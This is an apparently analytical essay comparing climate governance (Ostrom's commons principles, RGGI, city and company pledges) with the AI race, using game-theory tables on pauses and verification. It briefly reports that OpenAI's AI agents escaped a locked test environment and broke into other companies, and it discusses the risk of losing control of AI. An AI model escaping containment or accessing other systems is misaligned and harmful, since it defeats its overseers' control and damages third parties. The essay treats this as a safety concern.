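| Rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more contribute more | Farmers take water in a fixed order, but in a drought the neediest crops come first. Those who get the most water pay the most |
| Most users can help change the rules | Farmers meet every two or three years to elect their canal's officers |
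| Monitors are users or answer to them | Farmers watch whoever is ahead of them in the queue, and guards patrol the canals |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | In the 1400s, water thieves in nearby Castellón usually paid a few pennies |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Each canal's farmers make their own rules, and no outside authority enforces them from day to day |
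| Large systems have several layers | The heads of the canals meet to decide what to do when the river is low |

Monitoring takes very little effort in Valencia because the next farmer in the queue is already waiting at the canal. Castellón's records suggest that monitoring worked there. Ostrom estimated that farmers in Castellón had about 25,000 chances to steal water in a year, and the guards recorded about 200 thefts. The guards surely missed some, but the rate would be low even if there were four times as many.

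These farmers practise conditional cooperation. Each keeps to the rules because he can see that nearly everyone else does.

For *Encounters with the moral economy of water*, Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador (2014) went back to Valencia and interviewed farmers. The court still met every Thursday but rarely had a complaint to hear. The growing city was a bigger threat to the irrigation system than cheating. The irrigated area shrank from about 16,000 hectares in 1965 to 9,400 in 2009, partly because Valencia spread over it.

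### Testing the principles

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies describing 77 separate cases. For every design principle, the cases that supported it outnumbered those that didn't by at least two to one.

Having monitors who answer to the users made the clearest difference. Where the studies gave enough information, 27 of 29 successful communities had such monitors, compared with one of nine that failed. Layered organisation had the weakest support, since it was present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures. This is awkward for a polycentric approach to climate policy, which depends on linking small bodies to larger ones.

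Cox and colleagues worked at the research centre that Ostrom had co-founded, and they relied on each study's criteria for success. Cause and effect can also be reversed, since some Indian villages seem to have hired guards because their forests were in bad condition. The review covers only communities, and Cox and colleagues were unsure whether the principles apply on a larger scale.

### Ostrom's argument for climate

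Ostrom began with the local benefits of cutting emissions. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and cleaner air helps the city that cleans it. In the ten-country game, a country that cuts emissions alone loses 3. If the cut also saves it 3.5 in hospital bills, it has a net gain of 0.5.

She also thought that people trust one another more easily in small groups, where they can see what others do. In 2008, Sacramento's electricity company sent 35,000 customers statements comparing their energy use with their neighbours', with smiley faces for those who used little. These customers used 2 percent less energy than those who got ordinary statements, a small but real effect.

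Ostrom's third argument was that people learn more from many trials than from a single worldwide policy, which repeats its mistakes everywhere. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, let factories in developing countries sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. She cites an estimate that buyers paid €4.7 billion for cuts that cost about €100 million. Some manufacturers produced more of the gas to sell credits for destroying it.

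Local trials have a mixed record too. Berkeley, California, lent property owners money for solar panels and collected the repayments through their property taxes. Applicants claimed all of the $1.5 million pilot fund within ten minutes, though most later dropped out. Other places copied the idea, but most of the schemes for homes stopped after the federal mortgage regulator objected in 2010.

German towns provide a better example. In the 1990s Aachen and several others began paying owners of solar panels enough to cover their costs. The national government adopted the idea in 2000, when it introduced guaranteed prices for solar power. The policy did a great deal for the climate, almost entirely because other governments copied it rather than through Aachen's own panels.

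### What the atmosphere lacks

Nobody can be kept from using the atmosphere, so it fails Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries. It also fails her second, that costs should match benefits, since the countries that emit the most are often not those that suffer the most. The Paris Agreement has no penalties, so it lacks the graduated sanctions in her fifth principle.

The people matter as much as the rules. Ostrom's farmers lived side by side and expected their grandchildren to work the same land. None of her long-lived systems had users who differed greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Countries differ enormously in all these ways, and some depend on selling oil.

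Ostrom acknowledged that small commons are much easier to govern than global ones. She hoped that trust would grow within cities and regions, and that shared information and monitoring would connect them. The second hope is doubtful, because someone in Boston who sees neighbours insulating their homes learns nothing about whether Ohio will close its coal plants.

### The northeastern carbon market

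The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a good test, because American states created it without waiting for a national law or a treaty. Since 2009, its members have capped carbon dioxide from power plants and made the plants buy a permit for every ton. Courtin (2026) reports in *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* that it now covers 11 states, whose power plants emit half as much as in 2005.

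Acadia Center's *RGGI 10 Years in Review* (2019) found that these emissions had fallen 47 percent since 2008, nearly twice as fast as in the rest of the country. Both sources come from environmental groups, and neither figure isolates the effect of the permits. Cheap shale gas was replacing coal across the eastern United States in the same years.

Emissions also moved elsewhere, which economists call *leakage*. *The impact of climate policy on fossil fuel consumption* estimates that the programme cut emissions by 4.8 million tons a year in member states but raised them by 3.5 million tons in nearby states, which would cancel almost three quarters of the cut. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff, in *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018), also found that coal plants inside the region ran less while gas plants around it ran more. The size of the leakage is uncertain, because cheap local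 gas also encouraged plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio to burn more of it.

Higher permit prices could make leakage worse. At the September 2026 price of $37.65 a ton, an efficient New Jersey gas plant that emits 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour pays about $15 for permits for each megawatt-hour. If its other costs are $30, it must charge $45. A coal plant farther west that pays nothing for its carbon can win the sale by charging $35, although it emits more than twice as much.

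The consulting firm TCR modelled this effect in testimony to Maryland's legislature in 2026. It estimated that RGGI adds 2.9 million tons of emissions a year across the grid that New Jersey shares with these coal plants. If only Delaware and Maryland took part, the increase would be 0.2 million tons. The states could offset some of the increase by spending permit revenue on saving energy. They could also charge for the carbon in imported electricity, as California does.

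The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raised over $1 billion, more than any earlier auction (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*). Permits sold for about $3 in the first auction, in 2008. States can use the auction money to cut emissions or lower electricity bills (Aton and Zhang, 2026, *Climate cash is about to pour into East Coast states*). Virginia plans to give some of it to electricity customers (Hafner, 2026, *Virginia is back in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*).

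Virginia left at the end of 2023 under a Republican governor and returned in July 2026 under a Democrat. New Jersey left in 2011 and came back in 2020 after a similar change of governor. Neither state left because the others were cheating, so the programme's membership seems to depend more on disputes within each state over who gains and who loses than on trust between states.

### City and company pledges

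Many cities report that they are keeping their climate promises. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 European cities with climate targets for 2020 and found that about 60 percent were on track to meet them. But national and EU policies were also cutting those cities' emissions, so the progress was not all due to the cities' own efforts.

Their figures may be wrong too. Kevin Gurney and colleagues (2021) compared 48 American cities' reports with independent estimates and found that the cities had understated their emissions by 18 percent on average. An error that large could hide years in which a city failed to cut its emissions.

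Companies face little pressure to keep their pledges. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 60 percent met them, 9 percent missed them, and 31 percent stopped mentioning them. News organisations covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Reported cuts can also be misleading. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies that reported cutting emissions from purchased energy by about 30 percent in four years. Not counting the renewable energy certificates they had bought, which often add no new clean power, the cut was about 10 percent.

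Cities, companies and other groups have also formed international initiatives. Katharina and Axel Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 of them for four basic features: an emissions target, an incentive to meet it, a baseline, and monitoring. About half had none of the four, and fewer than 15 percent had three or more.

These results are evidence against many existing pledges, but they fit Ostrom's theory well. She had found that regular monitoring helped forests more than trust or formal organisation did, and most climate initiatives have not included regular monitoring.

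### When the federal government withdraws

After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance. About half the states have since joined. The alliance says its members' emissions in 2023 were 24 percent below the 2005 level, compared with about a fifth for the whole country. Many members already had stronger climate policies and less heavy industry before 2017, which may explain part of the difference.

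In his second term, Trump moved against the states' own climate policies. In April 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state climate laws. In June he signed a measure revoking California's permission to set stricter rules for new cars, which other states had copied. Ostrom's seventh principle requires governments to let users make their own rules, and the American states can't count on that. Still, California extended its carbon market to 2045 that September, so federal opposition has not stopped all state action.

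### The treaty theorists' objection

Economists who study treaties can reply that a city has even more reason to free-ride than a country, because it gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own cuts. The economist Michael Hoel also showed in 1991 that cutting emissions before a negotiation can weaken a country's bargaining position, and total emissions may end up higher.

A cap can cancel local efforts too. If people in Boston save electricity, local power plants need fewer permits, and plants in other member states can use the spare ones. The saving cuts emissions only if the states respond by lowering the cap, as they have done several times.

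Ostrom's point about local benefits answers the free-riding objection only for emissions cuts that save money or clean the local air. A polycentric system does not guarantee that those cuts will be enough to protect the climate.

### The left's objections and its own commons

Critics on the left object that Ostrom's approach ignores power. Small bodies can be easier for the rich to control than large ones. In Ohio, for example, an electricity company spent about $60 million on a bribery scheme involving the speaker of the state House. In 2019 the legislature passed a law that subsidised two coal plants and weakened clean energy rules.

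The Marxist geographer David Harvey argued in 2011 that Hardin had blamed the wrong kind of property. The herdsmen shared the pasture but owned their cattle privately, and if they had owned the cattle in common too, no herdsman would have gained by adding more. This is a good point about a single village, but ten villages that each owned a common herd would face the same problem on a shared pasture, as countries with state-owned oil companies do. Harvey also doubted that small self-governing groups could manage global problems, and warned that giving them more autonomy can increase inequality.

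Other anti-capitalists claim the commons as their own model. George Caffentzis and Silvia Federici see shared land, water and care as the beginnings of a society that doesn't depend on profit. They complain that institutions such as the World Bank, for which Ostrom wrote her climate paper, have adopted the language of the commons to make markets work better.

The idea has had some practical success. In 2011, about 95 percent of voters in an Italian referendum rejected rules that favoured private water companies, after a campaign that called water a common good. Naples then turned its water company into a public body. In Denmark, a cooperative with more than 8,000 members built half of the Middelgrunden wind farm off Copenhagen, which opened in 2001. Its members share control and earn a return by selling power on the market, so it could appeal to economists as much as to socialists.

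### Is it a third diagnosis?

Free-market writers also like Ostrom's approach. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, extends her argument and lists competition among decision makers as an advantage. A single diagnosis is unlikely to suit Mercatus, Caffentzis and the World Bank.

Ostrom thought that waiting for a global solution had itself become a cause of delay. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (Cole, 2015) also traces scholars' interest in smaller-scale policies to the lack of progress in global talks. But Ostrom otherwise kept the economists' diagnosis, so polycentric governance is mainly a way of acting on climate change, and people can use it whatever they think the cause is.

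Someone worried about free-riding can start a climate club with a few willing countries. Someone who blames fossil fuel interests can build clean industries where those interests are weak, and an anti-capitalist can campaign for public power in one state, as New York's socialists did. Their opponents can also choose where to act, so a coal company that loses in New Jersey may sell more power from Ohio.

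## What do the two sides of the AI argument take from climate politics?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are competing to build more capable AI, and many of their employees fear that they are moving too fast to keep it under control. People disagree about why the companies don't slow down, much as they disagree about the social causes of climate change. AI safety advocates, who try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, mostly blame a failure to coordinate, while many critics on the left blame the pursuit of profit.

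### Moloch

Safety advocates often use the word *Moloch* for competition that drives everyone to an outcome nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this use in a 2014 essay. The name comes from a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm has one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so each has a reason to pollute, just as each herder in Hardin's pasture has a reason to add cows.

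Alexander thought new technology keeps creating such traps, and he noted that polluting the air to make goods faster wasn't a problem before the steam engine. Malm's account of the steam engine differs in that the mill owners wanted an advantage over their workers as well as over one another.

### Would the companies slow down together?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control. It says the world might need more time, but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is close to the economists' explanation of climate failure, although the statement doesn't mention climate change and some signers compared AI to nuclear weapons instead.

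The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi cites a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that it played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

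Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that races while the other slows down gains more than 3, say 4, so it races whatever the other does. But if a company fears its own AI enough, racing alone may be worth only 2 to it, and it would slow down if it was sure the other would too. The signers seem to see themselves this way, as conditional cooperators. Investors who worry less about AI may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

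Climate politics gives some reason to doubt people who say they are only waiting for others to act. President Bush blamed China and India when he rejected Kyoto, but complaints from American coal producers explain his decisions better. AI executives also cite China. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that if America slowed down, China or someone else might make faster progress.

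A company that worries only about losing ground to its rivals should welcome rules that bind them too. Altman asked Congress for regulation at the same hearing. But he also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if its AI rules became too strict, a threat he soon withdrew. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, lobbied to exempt models like the one behind ChatGPT. The European rules would have covered any rival selling there, so fear of falling behind can't fully explain this resistance. The companies seem more to have been defending their assets. Endorsing "Pacing the Frontier" is a much easier test, because the statement doesn't yet require them to give anything up.

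A real slowdown would also hurt many people outside the companies. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. If so, even a perfectly enforced agreement between the companies would face a distributive conflict at home.

### Why not call it capitalism?

In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan asked why people with this worry avoid the subject of capitalism. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people.) He had been struck by an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, who warns that AI could destroy humanity. Tegmark said that Moloch was tricking AI companies into their race. Carrigan thought Tegmark was sometimes just describing capitalist competition and sometimes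 treating Moloch as a real force in the world.

Malm and Hornborg made a similar objection to blaming "humankind" for climate change, since a vague name can hide who made the decisions and who profited from them. But this criticism fits Tegmark better than Alexander, whose essay lists capitalism among its examples and calls it a big part of what Moloch means. Alexander wanted a word for what capitalism has in common with his other examples, including arms races and cancer cells, which don't seek profit.

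Naomi Klein sees AI and climate change as parts of the same problem. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute before a 2026 AI summit in India, she described the technology industry, the fossil fuel industry and the state as a "three-legged stool", with each leg supporting the others. She said solar power had become cheaper than gas, and fossil fuel companies were panicking about losing their markets. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, gave them a new market, she argued. Canada, for instance, had built facilities to export liquefied gas to Asia, but Asian buyers were less interested than it had hoped, and Canadians were now talking about building data centres to use the gas.

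This fits the theory of asset revaluation. If data centres make a gas field more valuable, its owners have more money and more reason to fight climate policy. The physicist and writer Adam Becker argues in DeSmog's *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies* (2026) that promises of a future AI that will solve climate change are a form of climate denial. The companies making these promises had ambitious clean energy goals until recently, but are now turning to oil and gas.

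Klein's account is less convincing about demand for AI. She says businesses aren't getting the efficiency they expected and governments are buying "faulty tech" because they fear being left behind. But a Jacobin review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (September 2026), describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give hard problems to Anthropic's model, Claude. When he does, it produces an impressive solution within minutes. If customers want AI for what it can do, the industry needs less help from the state than Klein suggests. Data centres can also run on clean power, so a high enough carbon price could reduce their reliance on gas without ending the AI race.

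In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders take a more moderate view. They compare AI to the steam engine and argue that people often blame the technology for what markets do with it. A medical practice could use an AI assistant to give each doctor more time with patients, or it could fire four doctors out of five and give the fifth all their patients. They say market incentives will determine which happens. They want governments to enforce antitrust law, tax companies' profits and make them pay the energy and environmental costs of AI.

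These proposals are closer to Nordhaus's carbon price than to Malm's or Huber's politics, since private companies would keep building AI. Schneier and Sanders also reject a pause because they want to steer AI towards the public benefit rather than slow it down. That approach works well for jobs and electricity bills but less well for loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Competition may have made OpenAI less careful, but a publicly owned laboratory testing the same agents could have had the same accident.

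### Would a socialist country have raced too?

Lovely wrote his article for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, partly because he thought the left was ignoring the danger of human extinction. He concluded that the conflict was "capitalism versus humanity". He ended the article by comparing AI companies to ExxonMobil, which he says had discovered "conclusively" by 1977 that its product caused global warming and then lied about it. This exaggerates what Exxon knew. Its scientists were no further ahead than others, who didn't find clear evidence of human influence on the climate until the 1990s. Lovely notes that scientists are much further from a consensus about losing control of AI than about climate change.

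His best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Its founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that the pursuit of profit would not corrupt the company. The board fired Altman on a Friday. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and most of them threatened to accept unless Altman returned. The employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within a week, and most of the board members who had fired him were gone. An anti-capitalist would predict this result when someone gets in the way of investors, though later reporting suggested that the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, not because of a particular dispute about safety.

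One reader replied to Lovely that the Soviet Union had no capitalists but still raced to build nuclear and biological weapons, and had disasters with nuclear power and anthrax. The reader added that China's government also pushes AI for security and national power. Lovely agreed that a socialist country would face strong pressure to build AGI. But he answered that governments also have to think about stability and public support, while a company can take the profit from automation and leave others to bear the risk. He noted that the leading AI developers are all corporations.

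The record of planned economies partly supports both sides. East Germany's government owned both the power stations and the hospitals, so it bore the cost of its own pollution, but it polluted anyway. A government that bears the risks of AI therefore won't necessarily limit them. But Lovely doesn't need to show that socialism would be safe. He could be right that companies seeking profit are driving the race today, even if generals or party officials would drive it under another system.

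### Oil companies hid the danger, but AI companies announce it

ExxonMobil spent years telling the public that climate science was uncertain, whereas AI executives have warned that their own products might cause human extinction. In 2023, Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that warnings about extinction serve the same purpose as casting doubt on evidence of harm. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, and mainly compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to such evidence by asking for more research. In early 2023, European politicians were working on a law about harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination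 and faked images. He says talk of extinction made these harms seem minor and suggested that only the companies could control what they were building. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but didn't pause.

Some of the warnings are too old to have been a response to that law, although the timing is suggestive. Altman said in 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". He started to sound less alarmed in 2023, as his company became more powerful. In January he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but by November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If extinction warnings were mainly a way to protect the business, you would expect him to have given more of them as the business grew.

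The list of signatures is also evidence against an industry-wide plan. Lovely found that most of the nearly 700 people who signed the extinction statement were academics. No Meta executives signed, nor did anyone from Amazon, Apple or IBM. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk for a foundation that funds safety work, told him that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief", because it implies very strict legal limits on the companies.

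Sincere warnings can still be useful to the companies. The computer scientist Deborah Raji suggested to Lovely that if technology companies have to be the villains, they would prefer the harm to be abstract and far in the future. BP's use of the carbon footprint is a closer comparison than Exxon's denial, because BP promoted an idea that environmentalists sincerely believed in. AI companies could similarly have adopted a real concern and emphasised the parts that suited them.

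Researchers could test whether AI companies exaggerate or play down the danger of extinction by comparing their internal documents with their public statements, as Supran and Oreskes did for ExxonMobil. Strategy memos in which the companies treated extinction as a talking point would support Kayser-Bril, while signs that they worried more in private than in public would suggest that they were playing the danger down.

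### The fossil fuel community

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

He thought AI safety worked this way. People who worried about dangerous AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Why didn't safety advocates treat the companies as environmentalists treat Exxon?

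Alexander answered that the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim". He argued that shaming them would mostly hurt those capable of feeling shame. If OpenAI slowed down, China or a less careful company such as Facebook might take the lead. Safety researchers would also lose access to the latest models, and other AI scientists might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

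Oil producers use a similar argument when they say that somebody else would sell the oil they left in the ground. Estimates suggest that rivals would replace only part of it. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and it would probably depend on how far behind the rivals are and how much they learn by copying the leader. Shaming companies has also had some effect in climate politics. BP was among the first large companies to leave the Global Climate Coalition, and others followed, partly because shareholders and campaigners pressed them.

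Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, started out in environmental policy and rejects Alexander's approach. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigners had learned from Exxon not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative". He thinks some safety advocates still divide AI companies into good and bad ones, although all are in the same race.

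Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of danger AI is. Oil warms the planet when it works exactly as intended, so a safety team at Exxon could do little beyond telling the company to sell less. Engineers at a plane manufacturer, by contrast, can prevent crashes. Alexander says people on AI companies' safety teams probably have the plane comparison in mind. Working for the companies makes sense if dangerous behaviour in AI is a defect that engineers can fix in time. If they can't, or if the danger lies in what people will do with AI that works perfectly, de Simone's comparison with Exxon is better.

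### What campaigners borrowed

Most AI safety advocates used to work quietly, through research and advice to governments. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that they should copy climate activists, whose effective methods he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He pointed out that environmentalists in 1970 started protesting without a foolproof plan to stop climate change.

Some have followed this advice. PauseAI holds protests, and in 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including one who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI also says its local chapters are forming coalitions with unions, students, parents, health workers and artists. Supporters of the Green New Deal similarly tried to win over people who cared more about jobs or health care than about carbon.

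Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from having many groups with different tactics. She thinks they can work together because they all want to limit warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal. Screenwriters want to protect their jobs, neighbours want to stop a data centre, and some researchers want to prevent extinction. Climate campaigners may be less united than Rogers suggests, since they disagree about nuclear power and economic growth, but they can all measure progress in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

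Others think a broad coalition would do harm. The researcher Anton Leicht expects that simplistic slogans would dominate it and lead to unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that passionate people who poorly understand the problem would overwhelm the coalition, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

De Simone's other lesson from climate is to avoid becoming one party's cause "at all costs". PauseAI US accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. So far AI has divided people in unusual ways. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people, including prominent figures from the left and right, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Jacobin's reviewer notes that Musk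 has sided with a large labour union against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, has agreed with Barack Obama's national security adviser.

This may not last, since Republicans and Democrats also held similar views on global warming in 1997. An issue can seem bipartisan only because party leaders haven't taken sides yet.

### Data centres and campaign money

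Klein calls resistance to the AI build-out "the most unifying struggle I have ever seen" because it brings together people from both parties, and workers with environmentalists. She mentions campaigns in Memphis, where Musk's AI company burned gas to power its computers, and in dry parts of Spain. She compares them to the Indigenous-led campaign that stopped Canada's Northern Gateway oil pipeline. Young people in that campaign wrote love letters to the places they wanted to protect.

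The comparison with pipelines also suggests a limit to what local campaigns can achieve. When campaigners block a pipeline, much of the oil travels by rail instead, and a company that can't build a data centre in one town can look for another. A data centre is easier to relocate than a lignite mine, though it still needs land and a lot of electricity. Local campaigns could slow AI down if they succeeded in enough places to make sites scarce.

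Opponents of data centres also want different things. A company could satisfy many neighbours by paying for its own clean power and using less water. That would not reassure people who fear the AI itself, and it might speed up construction. Safety advocates who join these campaigns could lose their allies once the company makes a good enough offer.

The AI industry is also trying to influence politicians directly. Transformer reports that investors and executives, including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, backed a network of campaign groups that supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes those who don't. The network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Fossil fuel money helped make support for a carbon price politically dangerous for Republicans in 2010, but its effect was within one party, whose voters were already turning against climate policy.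 The AI industry may find it harder to have the same effect while both parties are divided over AI.

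## Which climate remedies could work on an AI race?

Governments and campaigners have tried to limit climate change with trade penalties, payments, lawsuits, pressure on investors and agreements among willing groups. People have proposed versions of all of these for AI. Whether they would work depends on how similar the two problems are. The biggest difference is that the winner of an AI race might gain at the loser's expense.

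### How the problems differ

| | Climate change | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to hold back | Billions of fuel users, or a few dozen large producers | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Time available | Decades | Perhaps a few years |
| Who gains from restraint | Everyone, and people nearby also get cleaner air | Everyone, if the danger is real |
| Prize for being first | Modest | Possibly a lasting military and economic lead |
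| Danger point | Uncertain, though scientists agree on the cause | Unknown, and experts disagree about how great the danger is |
| How easily others can see cheating | Fairly easily, from fuel use | With difficulty, except for large data centres |

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, suggests that AI might be an easier problem than climate change because it has few developers. But in Barrett's models, even three countries can be too many for an agreement when each gains a lot by staying out. The number of developers may also not stay small. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks some Chinese models are 80 to 90 percent as powerful as American ones, and that anyone can download and adapt these Chinese models.

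The speed of an AI race makes cooperation harder. According to an article in Resources, an environmental economics magazine, the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some experts expect AI catastrophes within several years. Countries that deal with each other for decades can reward cooperation and punish cheating, but a race that ends in three years leaves little time for either.

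Nobody knows how capable AI can become before it is too dangerous to build. In the threshold experiments, groups usually avoided disaster when they knew where the danger point was and usually failed when they didn't. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) describes climate change as a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific agreement, and AI as a fast one with none.

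Cheating would also be harder to detect in an AI agreement than in a climate one. Analysts can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they can't tell from the amount of electricity a data centre uses whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Chatham House, a British research institute, says China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

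In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) calculates a "Tragedy Index" on which AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change. The ranking depends on how he scores each problem, so the index is more useful as a list of obstacles than as a measurement.

### A race with and without a prize

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each hold back or race. A country that races gains 4 but does 3 of harm to each country, including itself. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

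| Shared loss only | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Racing leaves A better off by 1 whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and both lose 2. Any penalty above 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice. Economists see the climate problem in roughly this way.

Now suppose the leader also gains 10 and the other country loses 10, perhaps because the leader can dominate it militarily. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the gain and loss cancel out on average.

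| With a prize for the leader | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −13, 11 |
| A races | 11, −13 | −2, −2 |

The two countries still lose 2 each, but racing now leaves A better off by 11 whatever B does, so the penalty has to exceed 11. In general, it has to exceed a country's gain from racing, minus its share of the harm, plus the prize (4 − 3 + 10).

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) uses similar tables to argue that climate cooperation gets easier as the damage mounts, while the temptation to race for AI never shrinks. The first claim is too hopeful, since decades of mounting damage haven't stopped oil exporters from blocking agreements. The essay's best point, an objection to its own argument, is that a country can't benefit from winning the race if it loses control of its AI.

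Suppose whoever builds the AI first has a 30 percent chance of losing control of it, in which case both countries lose 30 instead of getting the results in the table. A can then expect to lose 1.3 by racing alone (0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 30), so it would rather hold back if B does. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because the danger is there anyway and A might win. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, so they need a way to check on each other more than a large penalty.

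With these numbers, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes about 27 percent. If losing control counts as a loss of 100 instead of 30, that threshold falls to about 10 percent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The numbers in the tables are invented, but they show why people who agree about the race can disagree about whether a mutual pause is possible.

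The prize may also be smaller than governments think. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If the payoff from a lead is only 2, a penalty just over 3 is enough to deter racing. But AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead permanent. And a government that believes in the prize will race for it even if it doesn't exist.

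### Would the United States pause if China did?

In September 2026, when leading AI researchers were calling for a slowdown, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Aklin and Mildenberger doubted that President Bush would have accepted the Kyoto Protocol even if China had taken on binding limits. It is similarly unclear whether Bessent would accept a pause if China did.

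Someone who believes the second table would race even if China stopped, so China's behaviour wouldn't matter to them. It would matter to someone whose fear of losing control is strong enough to put them in a stag hunt. Bessent has mostly talked about America's lead. In May he called keeping it "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss limits (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

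A pause that the United States and China could both verify would preserve the American lead, which should appeal to someone who only wants to stay ahead. The Trump administration did not propose one when Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", by which he meant no new rules. Xi said hours later that AI must always stay under human control.

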